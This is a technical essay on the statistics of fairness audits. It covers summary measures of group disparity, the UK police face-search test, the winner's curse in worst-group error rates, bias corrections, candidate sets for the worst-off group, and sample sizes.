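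In the sample where the highest false match rate was about 50 times the lowest, equal weights give a Fairness Discrepancy Rate of 0.974 and an Inequity Rate of about 16. If the highest false match rate rose tenfold, from about 0.05% to 0.5%, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate would fall only to 0.971, so an auditor could easily overlook a serious change. The Inequity Rate would rise to about 50, but it has no upper limit and its scale doesn't indicate whether 50 is bad. In the real data, it ranged from 2.4 to 26.4 with equal weights.

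Howard and colleagues turned these complaints into three criteria for a useful score:

- Both kinds of error should contribute in an intuitive way at ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
- The scale should have recognizable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum.
- The auditor should be able to calculate the score even when a group has no errors.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate fails the first criterion, and the Inequity Rate fails the other two. Their replacement is the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE:

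$$\text{GARBE} = \alpha\, G_{\text{false matches}} + (1-\alpha)\, G_{\text{misses}}$$

Each $G$ is a Gini coefficient across the groups, so a type of error with very low rates still counts in the total. With equal weights, the 126 algorithms scored between 0.165 and 0.618, where a lower score is more equal.

GARBE meets all three criteria, though it only loosely meets the first, which requires it to be "intuitive". The median Gini coefficient was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches. At those values, false matches contribute about 69% of the score, even though it is meant to weight the two errors equally.

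### Two algorithms that change places

Howard and colleagues plotted GARBE against the overall miss rate and discarded the dominated algorithms. Two of the remaining algorithms rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

| Algorithm | Overall miss rate | GARBE |
|---|---|---|
| didiglobalface-001 | 0.22% | 0.54 |
| intellifusion-001 | 0.38% | 0.37 |

In 10,000 comparisons of two photographs of the same person, didiglobalface-001 would miss about 22 matches and intellifusion-001 about 38. A buyer who wants the fewest misses would choose didiglobalface-001, but intellifusion-001 has more equal error rates across groups. Howard and colleagues leave the decision to the system's designers.

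I don't think these two figures are enough to decide. Doubling every group's miss rate leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, so intellifusion-001 could have the better GARBE score and still miss more people in all eight groups. Part of its advantage in GARBE may also come from false matches, which the overall miss rate doesn't include. A designer would need the 16 group rates behind each score, which Howard and colleagues released for all 126 algorithms.

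### The face search used by UK police

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports error rates for each combination of ethnicity and gender for the software that UK police use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces from the database. A false positive usually puts someone in the database at risk of becoming a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph.

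The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It then searched for them in a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the results could differ very little between groups. But software with no threshold also returns a list of faces when the right person isn't in the database. Every group then has a false positive rate of 100%, and this equality is as unhelpful as Model R's.

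The worst-off group depended on the threshold and the kind of error. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives in any group but missed 8.1% of the people who were in the database. The miss rate was 17.0% for Black men and 1.0% for Asian men. At 0.8, the overall miss rate fell to 1.0%, but 2.7% of searches for people not in the database produced a false positive. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.0% for white men.

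Reporting false positive rates by ethnicity alone would have been misleading. Black volunteers had a higher rate (5.5%) than Asian volunteers (4.0%), but Asian men had a much higher rate (5.3%) than Black men.

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points for their rate. If each supplied the average number of photographs, they account for about 590 searches, and treating those searches as independent would give a standard error of only 1.2 points. The larger figure is more believable because searches using photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, the difference between Black women and Black men is more than three times the standard error.

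### The ratio improves as the errors increase

Lowering the threshold below 0.8 produces slightly more true matches and many more false ones. The published rates for the six combined groups are enough to calculate the summary measures at each threshold.

| Threshold | Overall false positive rate | Black women (worst) | White men (best) | Gap | Worst ÷ best | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 points | undefined | 0.90 |
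| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 9.9 points | undefined | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% | 36.9 points | 24 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 63.2 points | 8.5 | 0.41 |

When the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.70, the false positive rate rises in every group and nearly doubles for Black women, yet the ratio and the Gini coefficient both improve. A police force that chose its threshold by the Gini coefficient would pick 0.70, which produces the most false matches of any threshold in the table. If it used the gap or the worst-group value instead, it would correctly pick 0.85.

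The average and the worst-group false positive rate can also lead to different thresholds. Suppose a police force will accept false positives in at most 3% of searches. A threshold of 0.80 meets that limit on average, but the rate for Black women at 0.80 is 9.9%, so a force that applies the limit to every group has to move to 0.85. NIST recommends setting the threshold by the group with the highest false positive rate.

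Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the share of people found from 99.0% to 97.4% overall, and from 98.9% to 95.3% for Black men. Those misses do not necessarily harm Black men. NIST points out that a person in a crime scene photograph may benefit from not being found, while the public loses if that person was guilty.

### Changing who the police search for

The overall rate of 2.7% describes volunteers with similar numbers of Asian, Black and white people, a mix that police searches are unlikely to have. The laboratory also gives arrest numbers, in which white men account for 69% of arrests across the six groups and Black women for 1%, the same share as group F in the audit of Model P.

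If the demographic mix of searches matched that of arrests, the average false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 would be about 0.6% instead of 2.7%, but the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%.

The laboratory did a similar calculation at a threshold of 0.70 and also counted which people in the database came back as the top false match. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these people were Black women and 4% were white men. With the arrest mix, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does.

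That is true of the makeup of the list, but the disparity remains. Under the arrest mix, Black women are 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top false matches, while white men are 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top false matches. A reader who saw only the shares of false matches could conclude that white men bear more of the burden than Black women.

The rates in real police work may differ from these. The national database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is about 100 times as many as the test used. For many algorithms, the false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the size of the database, although NIST warns that some behave differently. The test also used a 2020 version of the software, which its maker has since updated several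 times.

### How officials responded

Liberty Investigates reported that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that police forces had successfully opposed a measure to address it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The forces were counting leads, and an unchecked false positive counts as a lead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing.

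The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. That could mean the differences are small, or that the test was too small to detect them. The laboratory's criteria don't distinguish between the two, because they count a system as equitable if the variation between groups isn't statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for most other groups. The laboratory judged that variation too small to be significant, so the old software was already equitable by that criterion. The Home Office would make a stronger case by publishing the new algorithm's worst-group rate with its standard error.

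### What made the conclusions differ

| Audit | Overall result | Worst-group result | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades, IBM and Face++ | 12.1% and 10.0% errors | 34.7% and 34.5%, darker-skinned women | Face++ was better on average but no better for the group with the most errors |
| NIST, innovatrics_011 | 0.003% false matches | 1.4%, Nigerian women over 65 | NIST fixes the overall rate in advance, so only the group rates can differ between algorithms |
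| ITIF and Privacy SOS on NIST's 2019 data | Neither relied on an average | Misses similar across groups, false matches 10 to 100 times higher for Black women | One counted misses by the best algorithms, the other false matches by most algorithms |
| Howard and colleagues, didiglobalface-001 and intellifusion-001 | 0.22% and 0.38% misses | GARBE combines all eight groups and doesn't identify the worst | The miss rate measures how many errors there are, and GARBE how unevenly they fall |
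| UK police search, threshold 0.80 | 2.7% false positives, or about 0.6% with the arrest mix | 9.9%, Black women | The average depends on whom the police search for, and relative measures improve as false positives spread to every group |

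## Why the worst observed result is usually exaggerated

Group F's error rate of 18% under Model P comes from only 100 people, and it became the worst-group value because it was the highest of six estimates. A group's rate can be the highest because the model performs badly for that group, because the sample happened to contain an unusually high share of errors, or both. The highest observed rate therefore tends to overstate that group's true error rate. This exaggeration, called the winner's curse, also affects the gap and most other measures of disparity.

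### Why the lowest of several noisy results is too low

The argument is easiest to follow for accuracy, where the worst result is the lowest. As before, $\mu_k$ and $Y_k$ are the true and observed results in group $k$, here accuracies, and $Y_k$ equals $\mu_k$ on average. Call the group with the lowest true accuracy $j$. In any sample, the lowest observed accuracy is at most $Y_j$, because $Y_j$ is one of the results on the list. Averaging over all possible samples gives

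$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k Y_k\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y_j] = \mu_j = \min_k \mu_k$$

The two sides are equal only if group $j$ has or ties for the lowest observed accuracy in every sample. If another group sometimes scores lower, the lowest observed accuracy is on average below the lowest true accuracy. For error rates, the highest observed rate is on average at or above the highest true rate.

When the lowest observed accuracy falls below the true minimum across groups, it falls at least as far below the true accuracy of the group that produced it. That group may not be the one that truly fares worst, and if it isn't, its true accuracy is higher than the true minimum, so the gap is larger.

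### Equal groups that look unequal

Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of people in every group, so there is no disparity, and an auditor tests 50 people from each. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}$, or 5.7 percentage points.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists the average distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying that distance by 5.7 points gives the gap the auditor can expect between the highest and lowest results. On average, the lowest result is half that gap below 80%.

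| Groups | Expected range, in standard errors | Average lowest accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 76.8% | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 2.326 | 73.4% | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 3.078 | 71.3% | 17.4 points |
| 50 | 4.498 | 67.3% | 25.4 points |
| 100 | 5.015 | 65.8% | 28.4 points |

With 100 groups, the auditor would typically report a worst-group accuracy of about 66% and a gap of about 28 points for a model that treats every group the same. These figures use a normal approximation, and exact binomial probabilities give nearly the same answers, 65% and 28 points.

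The first few added groups have the largest effect. Going from 2 groups to 10 lowers the average worst result by 5.5 points, and going from 10 to 100 lowers it by another 5.5. Larger samples reduce the gap, but slowly. With 5,000 people in each of the 100 groups instead of 50, the average gap would still be 2.8 points.

### Small counties and small schools

When groups differ in size, the small ones tend to have both the best and the worst results. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) illustrates this with kidney cancer in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, often right next to each other. Both sets of counties have small populations. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths falls in the lowest category, but a single death would put it among the highest. Rates in the smallest counties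 range from 0 to about 20 per 100,000, while rates in the largest are all close to 5.

People misread the same pattern in schools. Small schools are common among the top performers, and foundations spent heavily on breaking up large ones. Wainer and a colleague checked 1,662 Pennsylvania schools and found that six of the 50 with the highest fifth-grade reading scores were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected by chance. However, nine of the 50 schools with the lowest scores were also among the smallest 3%.

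In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002), the economists Kane and Staiger found that school rewards and sanctions reflected this noise. North Carolina's smallest elementary schools were 23 times as likely as its largest to win a "Top 25" award for gains in test scores, though average gains hardly differed by school size. The state also sent assistance teams to some elementary schools because of poor results, and all but one of these schools were in the smallest 40%.

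California's rule was closer to a worst-group standard, because to win an award a school had to meet an improvement target for each sizeable racial, ethnic or low-income group as well as for the school as a whole. Kane and Staiger compare this to flipping a coin once for each group and paying only the schools that get heads every time. Among the smallest schools, racially mixed ones were almost half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, even though the mixed schools' scores had improved slightly more.

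An audit that requires every group to pass has the same problem. Suppose the classifier with 80% accuracy everywhere fails if any group of 50 scores below 70%. Each group has a 3% chance of scoring that low by bad luck, so the model fails 27% of the time with 10 groups and 96% with 100. A developer could improve the odds of passing by testing fewer groups.

With some base metrics, small groups tend to get the worst results but not the best ones. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it rates at 30% risk go on to have the outcome. The usual calibration error averages the distances between predicted and observed rates, and noise in either direction adds to these distances. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, warn that this error is therefore higher in smaller groups even when the score is equally well calibrated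 for everyone. In their simulations, a version that subtracts the expected noise and adapts how finely it divides the predictions was much less biased. Even without the winner's curse, an auditor who uses the standard version will tend to name a small group as the worst-off.

### Six biased summary measures

Lum and colleagues examined six ways to summarize disparities: the gap between the highest and lowest results, the ratio of the highest to the lowest, the largest deviation from the mean, the average deviation, the variance and the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality. All six were too high on average. The average deviation is too high because a group whose true accuracy equals the mean has a true deviation of zero, and sampling noise can only raise the observed deviation above that.

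They simulated audits of 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The true accuracies were evenly spaced from a lower limit up to 90%, and in one version every group was at 90%. With 1,000 simulations per setting, every measure overstated the true disparity, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. This can distort comparisons between attributes. If an auditor divides the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups of equal size, the model will tend to look less fair by language even if the true disparities are identical. (The pattern can differ when group sizes are very uneven.)

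The variance is the one measure for which they found an exact formula for the bias. With $\sigma_k$ for the standard error in group $k$ and $V$ for the variance across $K$ groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[V(Y)] = V(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

The observed variance is therefore too high by the average squared standard error, which an auditor can estimate and subtract. William Cochran published this correction in 1954 for combining results from different experiments. Lum and colleagues set the corrected variance to zero if it is negative.

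For Model P, subtracting the average squared standard error of 3.7 from the variance of 27.5 squared percentage points gives a corrected variance of 23.8 and lowers the standard deviation from 5.2 points to 4.9. For Model Q, the correction reduces the variance from 4.2 to 1.5 and the standard deviation from 2.0 points to 1.2. Noise accounts for about 13% of P's apparent variance and nearly two-thirds of Q's.

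### Why bootstrapping adds a second layer of noise

An auditor also needs to know how uncertain the corrected variance is, and usually estimates this with the bootstrap. For each group, the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the people already tested, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the variance. The auditor repeats this many times and uses the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

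That interval is wrong here, even with the correction. Suppose a group of 50 has a true accuracy of 80% but an observed accuracy of 74%. The bootstrap samples scatter around 74%, so they contain the original error of 6 points plus the new noise from resampling. Across repeated audits, the variance of a bootstrap result $Y_k^*$ is

$$\text{Var}(Y_k^*) = \sigma_k^2\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of people in the group. For large groups, this variance is almost exactly twice the original sampling variance, $\sigma_k^2$, so subtracting the sampling variance once removes only about half the noise. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts an estimate of the full variance from each bootstrap result.

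They tested the intervals in simulations of 5,000 people split into 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The true accuracy was either 80% in every group, as in the example with equal groups, or spread evenly across the groups from 10% to 90%. A good 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of simulations.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
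|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval excluded the true value in all 1,000 simulated audits, so an auditor who relied on it would have reported a disparity with apparent confidence every time.

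The double correction doesn't solve the problem for very small groups. Ferrara and colleagues caution that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for them. When a group has zero errors, the bootstrap gives an uncertainty of zero, as does the standard error formula.

### The Adult income data

The choice of estimator also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It classified 87.3% of the people in the test set correctly. They measured how much its selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate (the share of high earners it identified) varied across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age.

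The uncorrected intervals showed a clear disparity in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals for both included zero. The test set had about 14,650 people, but only about 15 were in the oldest age group and about 130 in the smallest racial group. Only the high earners in each group count towards its true positive rate.

An interval that includes zero doesn't rule out a real disparity, but an auditor who retrained the model because of the uncorrected figure might have made it less accurate for no benefit.

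### No equally simple correction for the worst group

The correction applies to the variance but not to the worst-group value. The bias in the variance depends only on the standard errors, which the auditor can estimate, but the bias in the worst-group value also depends on how far apart the true rates are, which the auditor is trying to find out.

In Model P, the size of the exaggeration depends heavily on how far apart the groups' true error rates are. If all six groups truly had the overall error rate of 5.6%, the highest observed rate would average about 7.2%, an exaggeration of 1.6 points. If instead the measured rates were exactly right, with F at 18% and E at 13%, the highest observed rate would average about 18.3% over repeated audits, because E would occasionally overtake F. That exaggeration is only 0.3 points, about a fifth as large, although the sample sizes and overall error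 rate are nearly the same in both cases. Subtracting 1.6 points from 18% would therefore overcorrect if F really has a much higher error rate than the other groups. Methods that adjust the interval for a selected group avoid assuming one fixed bias.

### Worst-group accuracy as groups multiply

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, ran image classification experiments with far more groups than usual. They redrew photographs of subjects such as birds, dogs and textures in styles such as clouds or autumn leaves. Each combination of a class and a style is a group, so 2 classes in 2 styles give 4 groups and 12 classes in 12 styles give 144. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style, which can lead a model to rely on style instead of subject. The test data were balanced.

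On two of the smaller datasets, textures and airplanes, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as the number of groups increased, even though average accuracy stayed fairly high. The results below are for a training method that cuts all groups to the same size.

| Dataset | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Plants | 78.6% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
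| Aerial scenes | 67.0% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Dogs | 46.5% | 50.1% | 34.9% |
| Airplanes | 52.6% | 69.4% | 21.5% |
| Textures | 54.3% | 33.3% | 4.3% |

Worst-group accuracy does not always fall as groups are added. It rose between 4 and 16 groups on four of the six datasets, and on birds it was the same with 64 groups as with 4. The winner's curse is also not the only cause of the fall, because the experiment adds classes along with groups. This makes the task harder, since guessing is right half the time with two classes and one time in eight with eight classes.

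Mussard and colleagues explain part of the fall with a formula that puts the lowest score among $G$ equally accurate groups $\sqrt{2\ln G}$ standard errors below the average. The formula gets the direction right but overstates the drop. For 100 groups, it gives 3.03 standard errors, compared with 2.51 from Cook's figures. SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* warns against using large-sample approximations of this kind for small or moderate samples, because they can be noticeably inaccurate even with 1,000 draws.

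Noise in the worst group also leads developers to choose worse models. Mussard and colleagues compared ways of choosing training settings on validation data with 64 groups. On five of the six datasets, choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group. The improvement was large for birds (94.2% against 84.2%) and plants (66.9% against 59.5%), but small for textures and airplanes. Even choosing by ordinary average accuracy beat choosing by the single worst group on four datasets, though most of those margins could be due to chance.

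Taking the worst group's result makes each model look too bad, but a developer who then picks the model with the best worst-group result introduces an error in the opposite direction, because the choice favors models that were lucky. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that such a choice may be sensible even though the estimate is too optimistic. Testing the chosen model on fresh data removes this optimism but not the exaggeration from picking the worst group.

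### Simulating a null baseline

Because chance alone produces a gap, an observed gap means little without knowing how large a gap chance would produce. That figure is the null baseline, and an auditor can find it for any summary measure with a short simulation:

1. Keep the real number of people in each group, and set every group's true error rate to the overall rate.
2. Draw a random number of errors for each group at that rate.
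3. Calculate the summary measure from the simulated results.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and record the average and how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the real one.

Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle the group labels among the people tested and recalculate the metric, which works for metrics that are hard to simulate, such as calibration error. If some people supplied several cases, as the volunteers in the UK police test did, the auditor has to shuffle whole people instead of single cases, or the baseline will be too low. The auditor also has to handle cases where a small simulated group contains no qualified applicants, which leaves rates such as the false negative rate undefined.

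Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, propose a version for one group at a time. They calculate the scores a group of the same size could get if its true rates matched those of a reference group, then find where the observed score falls among them. For example, if the reference accuracy is 75%, an observed accuracy of 80% among 100 people is higher than about 90% of those scores.

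The same calculation distinguishes Model P from Model Q. If group F had the overall error rate, its standard error would be 2.3 points under P and 2.5 under Q. These are smaller than the standard errors based on F's own rate because the overall rate is lower. F's observed error rate of 18% under P is 5.4 standard errors above the overall rate, while its 11% under Q is 1.8 above. If F had the overall rate, the exact binomial probability of a result at least as high as the one observed would be about one in 90,000 for P and 6% for Q.

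Those probabilities would be right if the auditor had chosen F before seeing the results. An auditor who looked at F because it came out worst needs the probability that at least one of the six groups would do that badly.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Observed worst-group value | 18% | 11% |
| Average worst-group value if all groups were equal | about 7% | about 8% |
| Probability of a value at least as high as observed | about 1 in 90,000 | about 7.5% |
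| Observed gap | 14 points | 5 points |
| Average gap if all groups were equal | about 3 points | about 3 points |

Including all six groups barely changes the probabilities, because only E and F are small enough to reach such rates by chance. With 20 groups the size of F, there would be a 73% chance that at least one would reach 11% under Q.

How extreme a result must be to count as evidence against a model also depends on the size of the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the lowest rejection rate that would be enough for each group size. Applied to errors under Model P, with a 5% threshold and a group chosen in advance, the same method requires 3 errors among 10 people, 11 among 100 or about 70 among 1,000. In a group of one, an error isn't enough, because it would happen 5.6% of the time anyway.

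P's disparity is therefore real, while most of Q's could be chance. But a disparity that chance could explain is not evidence that the groups are equal. Petersen and colleagues left out every group with fewer than 100 people in the test set when they analyzed juvenile justice data from Catalonia, and the results for the remaining small groups were still too uncertain to judge fairness reliably either way. Under Q, F's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, so the model may serve F as well as any other group, or its error rate for F may be more than twice the overall rate.

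## Finding out which group is really worst off

Chance alone would almost never produce differences as large as Model P's, so the audit shows that a disparity exists. The worst group's error rate is less certain, since F's true rate could be from about 10% to 26%. The identity of the worst group is the least certain, because E's true rate could be from about 8% to 18%, which overlaps with F's range.

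If the measured rates are exactly right, an auditor would need about 45 people from F to have an 80% chance of showing that F's error rate is above the overall rate, and about 1,050 people from each of E and F to have the same chance of showing that F's rate is above E's. F is 12 points above the overall rate but only 5 points above E, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference.

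The closer two groups' results are, the harder it is to tell which group is worse off, and the less a mistake affects the estimate of harm. A mistake can still misdirect repairs. If E consists of older applicants and F of recent immigrants, a developer who picks the wrong group may spend a year collecting the wrong data.

### Building a candidate set

Instead of naming one group, an auditor can report a candidate set, the groups that the data can't rule out as the one with the highest true error rate. For Model P, the steps are:

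1. Take one group and compare it with each of the other five.
2. For each comparison, divide the difference in error rates by its standard error, which is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$ for two separate groups.
3. Drop the group if any other group is worse by more than 2.33 standard errors. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for all six groups.

With a single comparison, a cutoff of 1.64 would give a 5% chance of dropping a group by mistake. Five comparisons give five chances to make that mistake, so the auditor divides the 5% by five, which is called a Bonferroni correction. The resulting 1% chance for each comparison gives the cutoff of 2.33.

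Suppose F really is the worst group. The auditor drops it only if another group looks significantly worse by chance. The probability of this is at most 1% in each of F's five comparisons, so at most 5% in total. The candidate set therefore contains the truly worst group at least 95% of the time, as far as the normal approximation holds. Testing all six groups needs no further correction, because the set is wrong only if it leaves out the truly worst group.

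| Group | Error rate | Strongest evidence that another group is worse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | D, by 4.98 standard errors | dropped |
| B | 5% | D, by 3.92 | dropped |
| C | 8% | F, by 2.55 | dropped |
| D | 9% | F, by 2.27 | kept |
| E | 13% | F, by 1.11 | kept |
| F | 18% | no group has a higher rate | kept |

F is clearly worse off than average, but the audit hasn't established that it is worse off than D or E. The best evidence that A and B are not the worst off comes from D, even though its rate is half of F's, because D has nine times as many people.

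D only just stays in. One more error in F would have removed it, and so would a common alternative test that pools the two groups' errors to calculate the standard error. The auditor should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. E stays in under either test. For Model Q, the same procedure keeps all six groups, although A and B are close to the cutoff. That audit therefore gives almost no evidence about which group is worst off under Q.

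Two or more groups can also tie for the worst true rate. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025), which studies the general problem of finding the lowest of several means, notes that "coverage" must then be defined carefully. The procedure above keeps each tied group at least 95% of the time, but it may keep them all at once less often.

### Ranks and league tables

Some auditors want to rank every group, which takes stronger evidence. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) gives a method for computing a range of possible ranks for every institution at once. From those ranges, a reader can list the candidates for best, second best and so on, with 95% confidence in all the lists together.

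A simple full ranking for Model P compares all 15 pairs of groups in both directions, which raises the cutoff to 2.94 standard errors. Counting from the worst, A and B could each rank fifth or sixth, and C, D, E and F could each rank anywhere from first to fourth. C is again a candidate for the worst, because the difference of 2.55 standard errors that ruled it out earlier is below the new cutoff. An auditor who only needs to know the worst group shouldn't use a full ranking, because the higher cutoff makes it harder to rule groups out.

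An auditor with money to help three groups might instead want a set that contains the three groups that are truly worst off. The free software package *csranks* (2024) calculates such sets. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a version that doesn't depend on large samples, for shares of a single sample such as party support in an opinion poll.

Statisticians have given similar warnings about hospitals and schools for decades. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, argued that comparisons between institutions must account for uncertainty. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied live birth rates and called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance". They warned that rankings could unfairly penalise or credit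 small clinics, but thought that further analysis could identify the few worth reviewing. Goldstein and Leckie (2008), in *School League Tables*, went further and called for school tables to no longer be published, because they don't tell parents what they need to know when choosing a school.

A parent using a school table has to choose a school, but a developer using an audit can investigate D, E and F together.

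### What happens when someone reruns the audit

Tomar measured how often the worst-off group changes between audits. The study used data from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, for four prediction tasks: income, employment, public health coverage and residential mobility. For each task, Tomar divided the data into training and test sets in 28 ways, some by year and some by holding out a state, and ran each split with five random seeds, for 560 audits in all. The survey's nine race codes and two sexes give 18 possible subgroups, of which about 12 had at least 25 people in a typical test set.

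The subgroup with the lowest accuracy was different in 58.4% of paired reruns of an ordinary model, although the runs differed only in their seed. The seed also determined which people's records the audit sampled, so the figure reflects new data as well as new randomness in the software. Tomar attributes the changes to subgroups whose accuracies are so close that their order varies from run to run.

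Tomar then compared the ordinary model with four methods meant to make it fairer. One of them, threshold optimization, sets a separate cutoff score for each group to make true and false positive rates similar across groups. Tomar flagged cases where this narrowed a gap by race or sex but lowered the accuracy of the worst subgroup. In 73.4% of those cases, a different subgroup was worst off than under the ordinary model.

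The 73.4% is only 15 points above the 58.4% for reruns, so on its own it might lead an auditor to overestimate how often the method shifts harm to a different group. Some of the change is probably real, because the confidence intervals don't overlap (71.2% to 75.7% against 52.8% to 63.8%). The baseline varies the sampled people, while the comparison between methods holds them fixed, which makes the 15 points an underestimate. But the baseline also seems to include every pair of reruns, not just those where the worst subgroup's accuracy fell, and that could raise or lower the excess.

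A second result looked like harm to one subgroup, but it may reflect chance and the choice of metric. Under threshold optimization, the hardest-hit subgroup's accuracy typically fell 7.6 points further than overall accuracy. The hardest-hit of a dozen small subgroups will look bad partly by chance, and two runs of the ordinary model differed by 5.6 points on the same measure. Plain accuracy also puts threshold optimization at a disadvantage, because the method is designed to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. On balanced accuracy, the hardest-hit subgroup's extra drop was 5.6 points under threshold optimization, compared with 6.2 between two runs of the ordinary model.

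The apparent concentration of harm was therefore small enough to be noise. Threshold optimization lowered balanced accuracy by 5.7 points in the population and by 3.2 points in the worst subgroup. Tomar concludes that it levelled down, making the model worse for everyone. Error rates can be similar across groups only at a level achievable for the group that is hardest to predict, so the method lowers performance for the other groups towards that level. Few auditors would have recommended the result, since accuracy stayed within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap.

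Instability also affected which method the audit recommended. Two reruns with complete data chose different methods 66.1% of the time when the rule was to choose the best worst-group accuracy, and 33.6% of the time when it was to choose the smallest gap in selection rates. Hiding race and sex labels from the methods, the problem Tomar had set out to study, changed the recommendation less often (37.3%, averaged over four selection rules) than rerunning the audit did (53.8%).

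### How many people a test needs

Before collecting data, an auditor can calculate how large a difference the audit is likely to find. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. To compare a group with a known rate $p$ and have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people in the group. The 1.96 is the cutoff for a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. Detecting that a group's error rate is 15% when the standard is 10% takes 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 280 people. (A fuller formula, which allows for the larger variance at 15%, gives about 316.) If the group is 1% of the population, a random sample has to include 28,000 people to contain 280 of them.

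Solving the same formula for $d$ gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a sample will usually reveal.

| People in the group | Minimum detectable difference from a 10% rate | Random sample needed if the group is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.9 points | 5,000 |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 10,000 |
| 280 | 5.0 points | 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 100,000 |
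| 7,000 | 1.0 point | 700,000 |

For group F, with 100 people, the minimum detectable excess over the overall rate is about 6.5 points under Model P and 6.9 points under Model Q. F's observed excess is 12.4 points under P and 4.5 under Q, so the audit of Q was too small to reliably detect an excess of that size.

For a false negative rate, only qualified applicants count towards these numbers. If one in five people in F is qualified, finding 280 of them takes 1,400 members of F, or a random sample of 140,000.

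An audit's power also depends on the choice of test. *FairTree* (2026) simulated audits of 500 people and varied the size of the smaller group from 250 down to 50. One test still had high power when the smaller group was a fifth of the sample, while another had low power at every group size. Before the audit, an auditor can estimate the planned test's power by running it on simulated data, which avoids relying on a formula that is rough for small groups.

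### Groups too small to show anything

Below a minimum sample size, even the worst possible result for a group can't be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated this resolution limit for tests of whether a model refuses one group more often than others.

| Refusal rate overall | Smallest result that counts as evidence of a higher rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 refusals among 10 people |
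| 40% | 8 among 10 |
| 50% | 9 among 10 |
| 90% | 35 among 35 |

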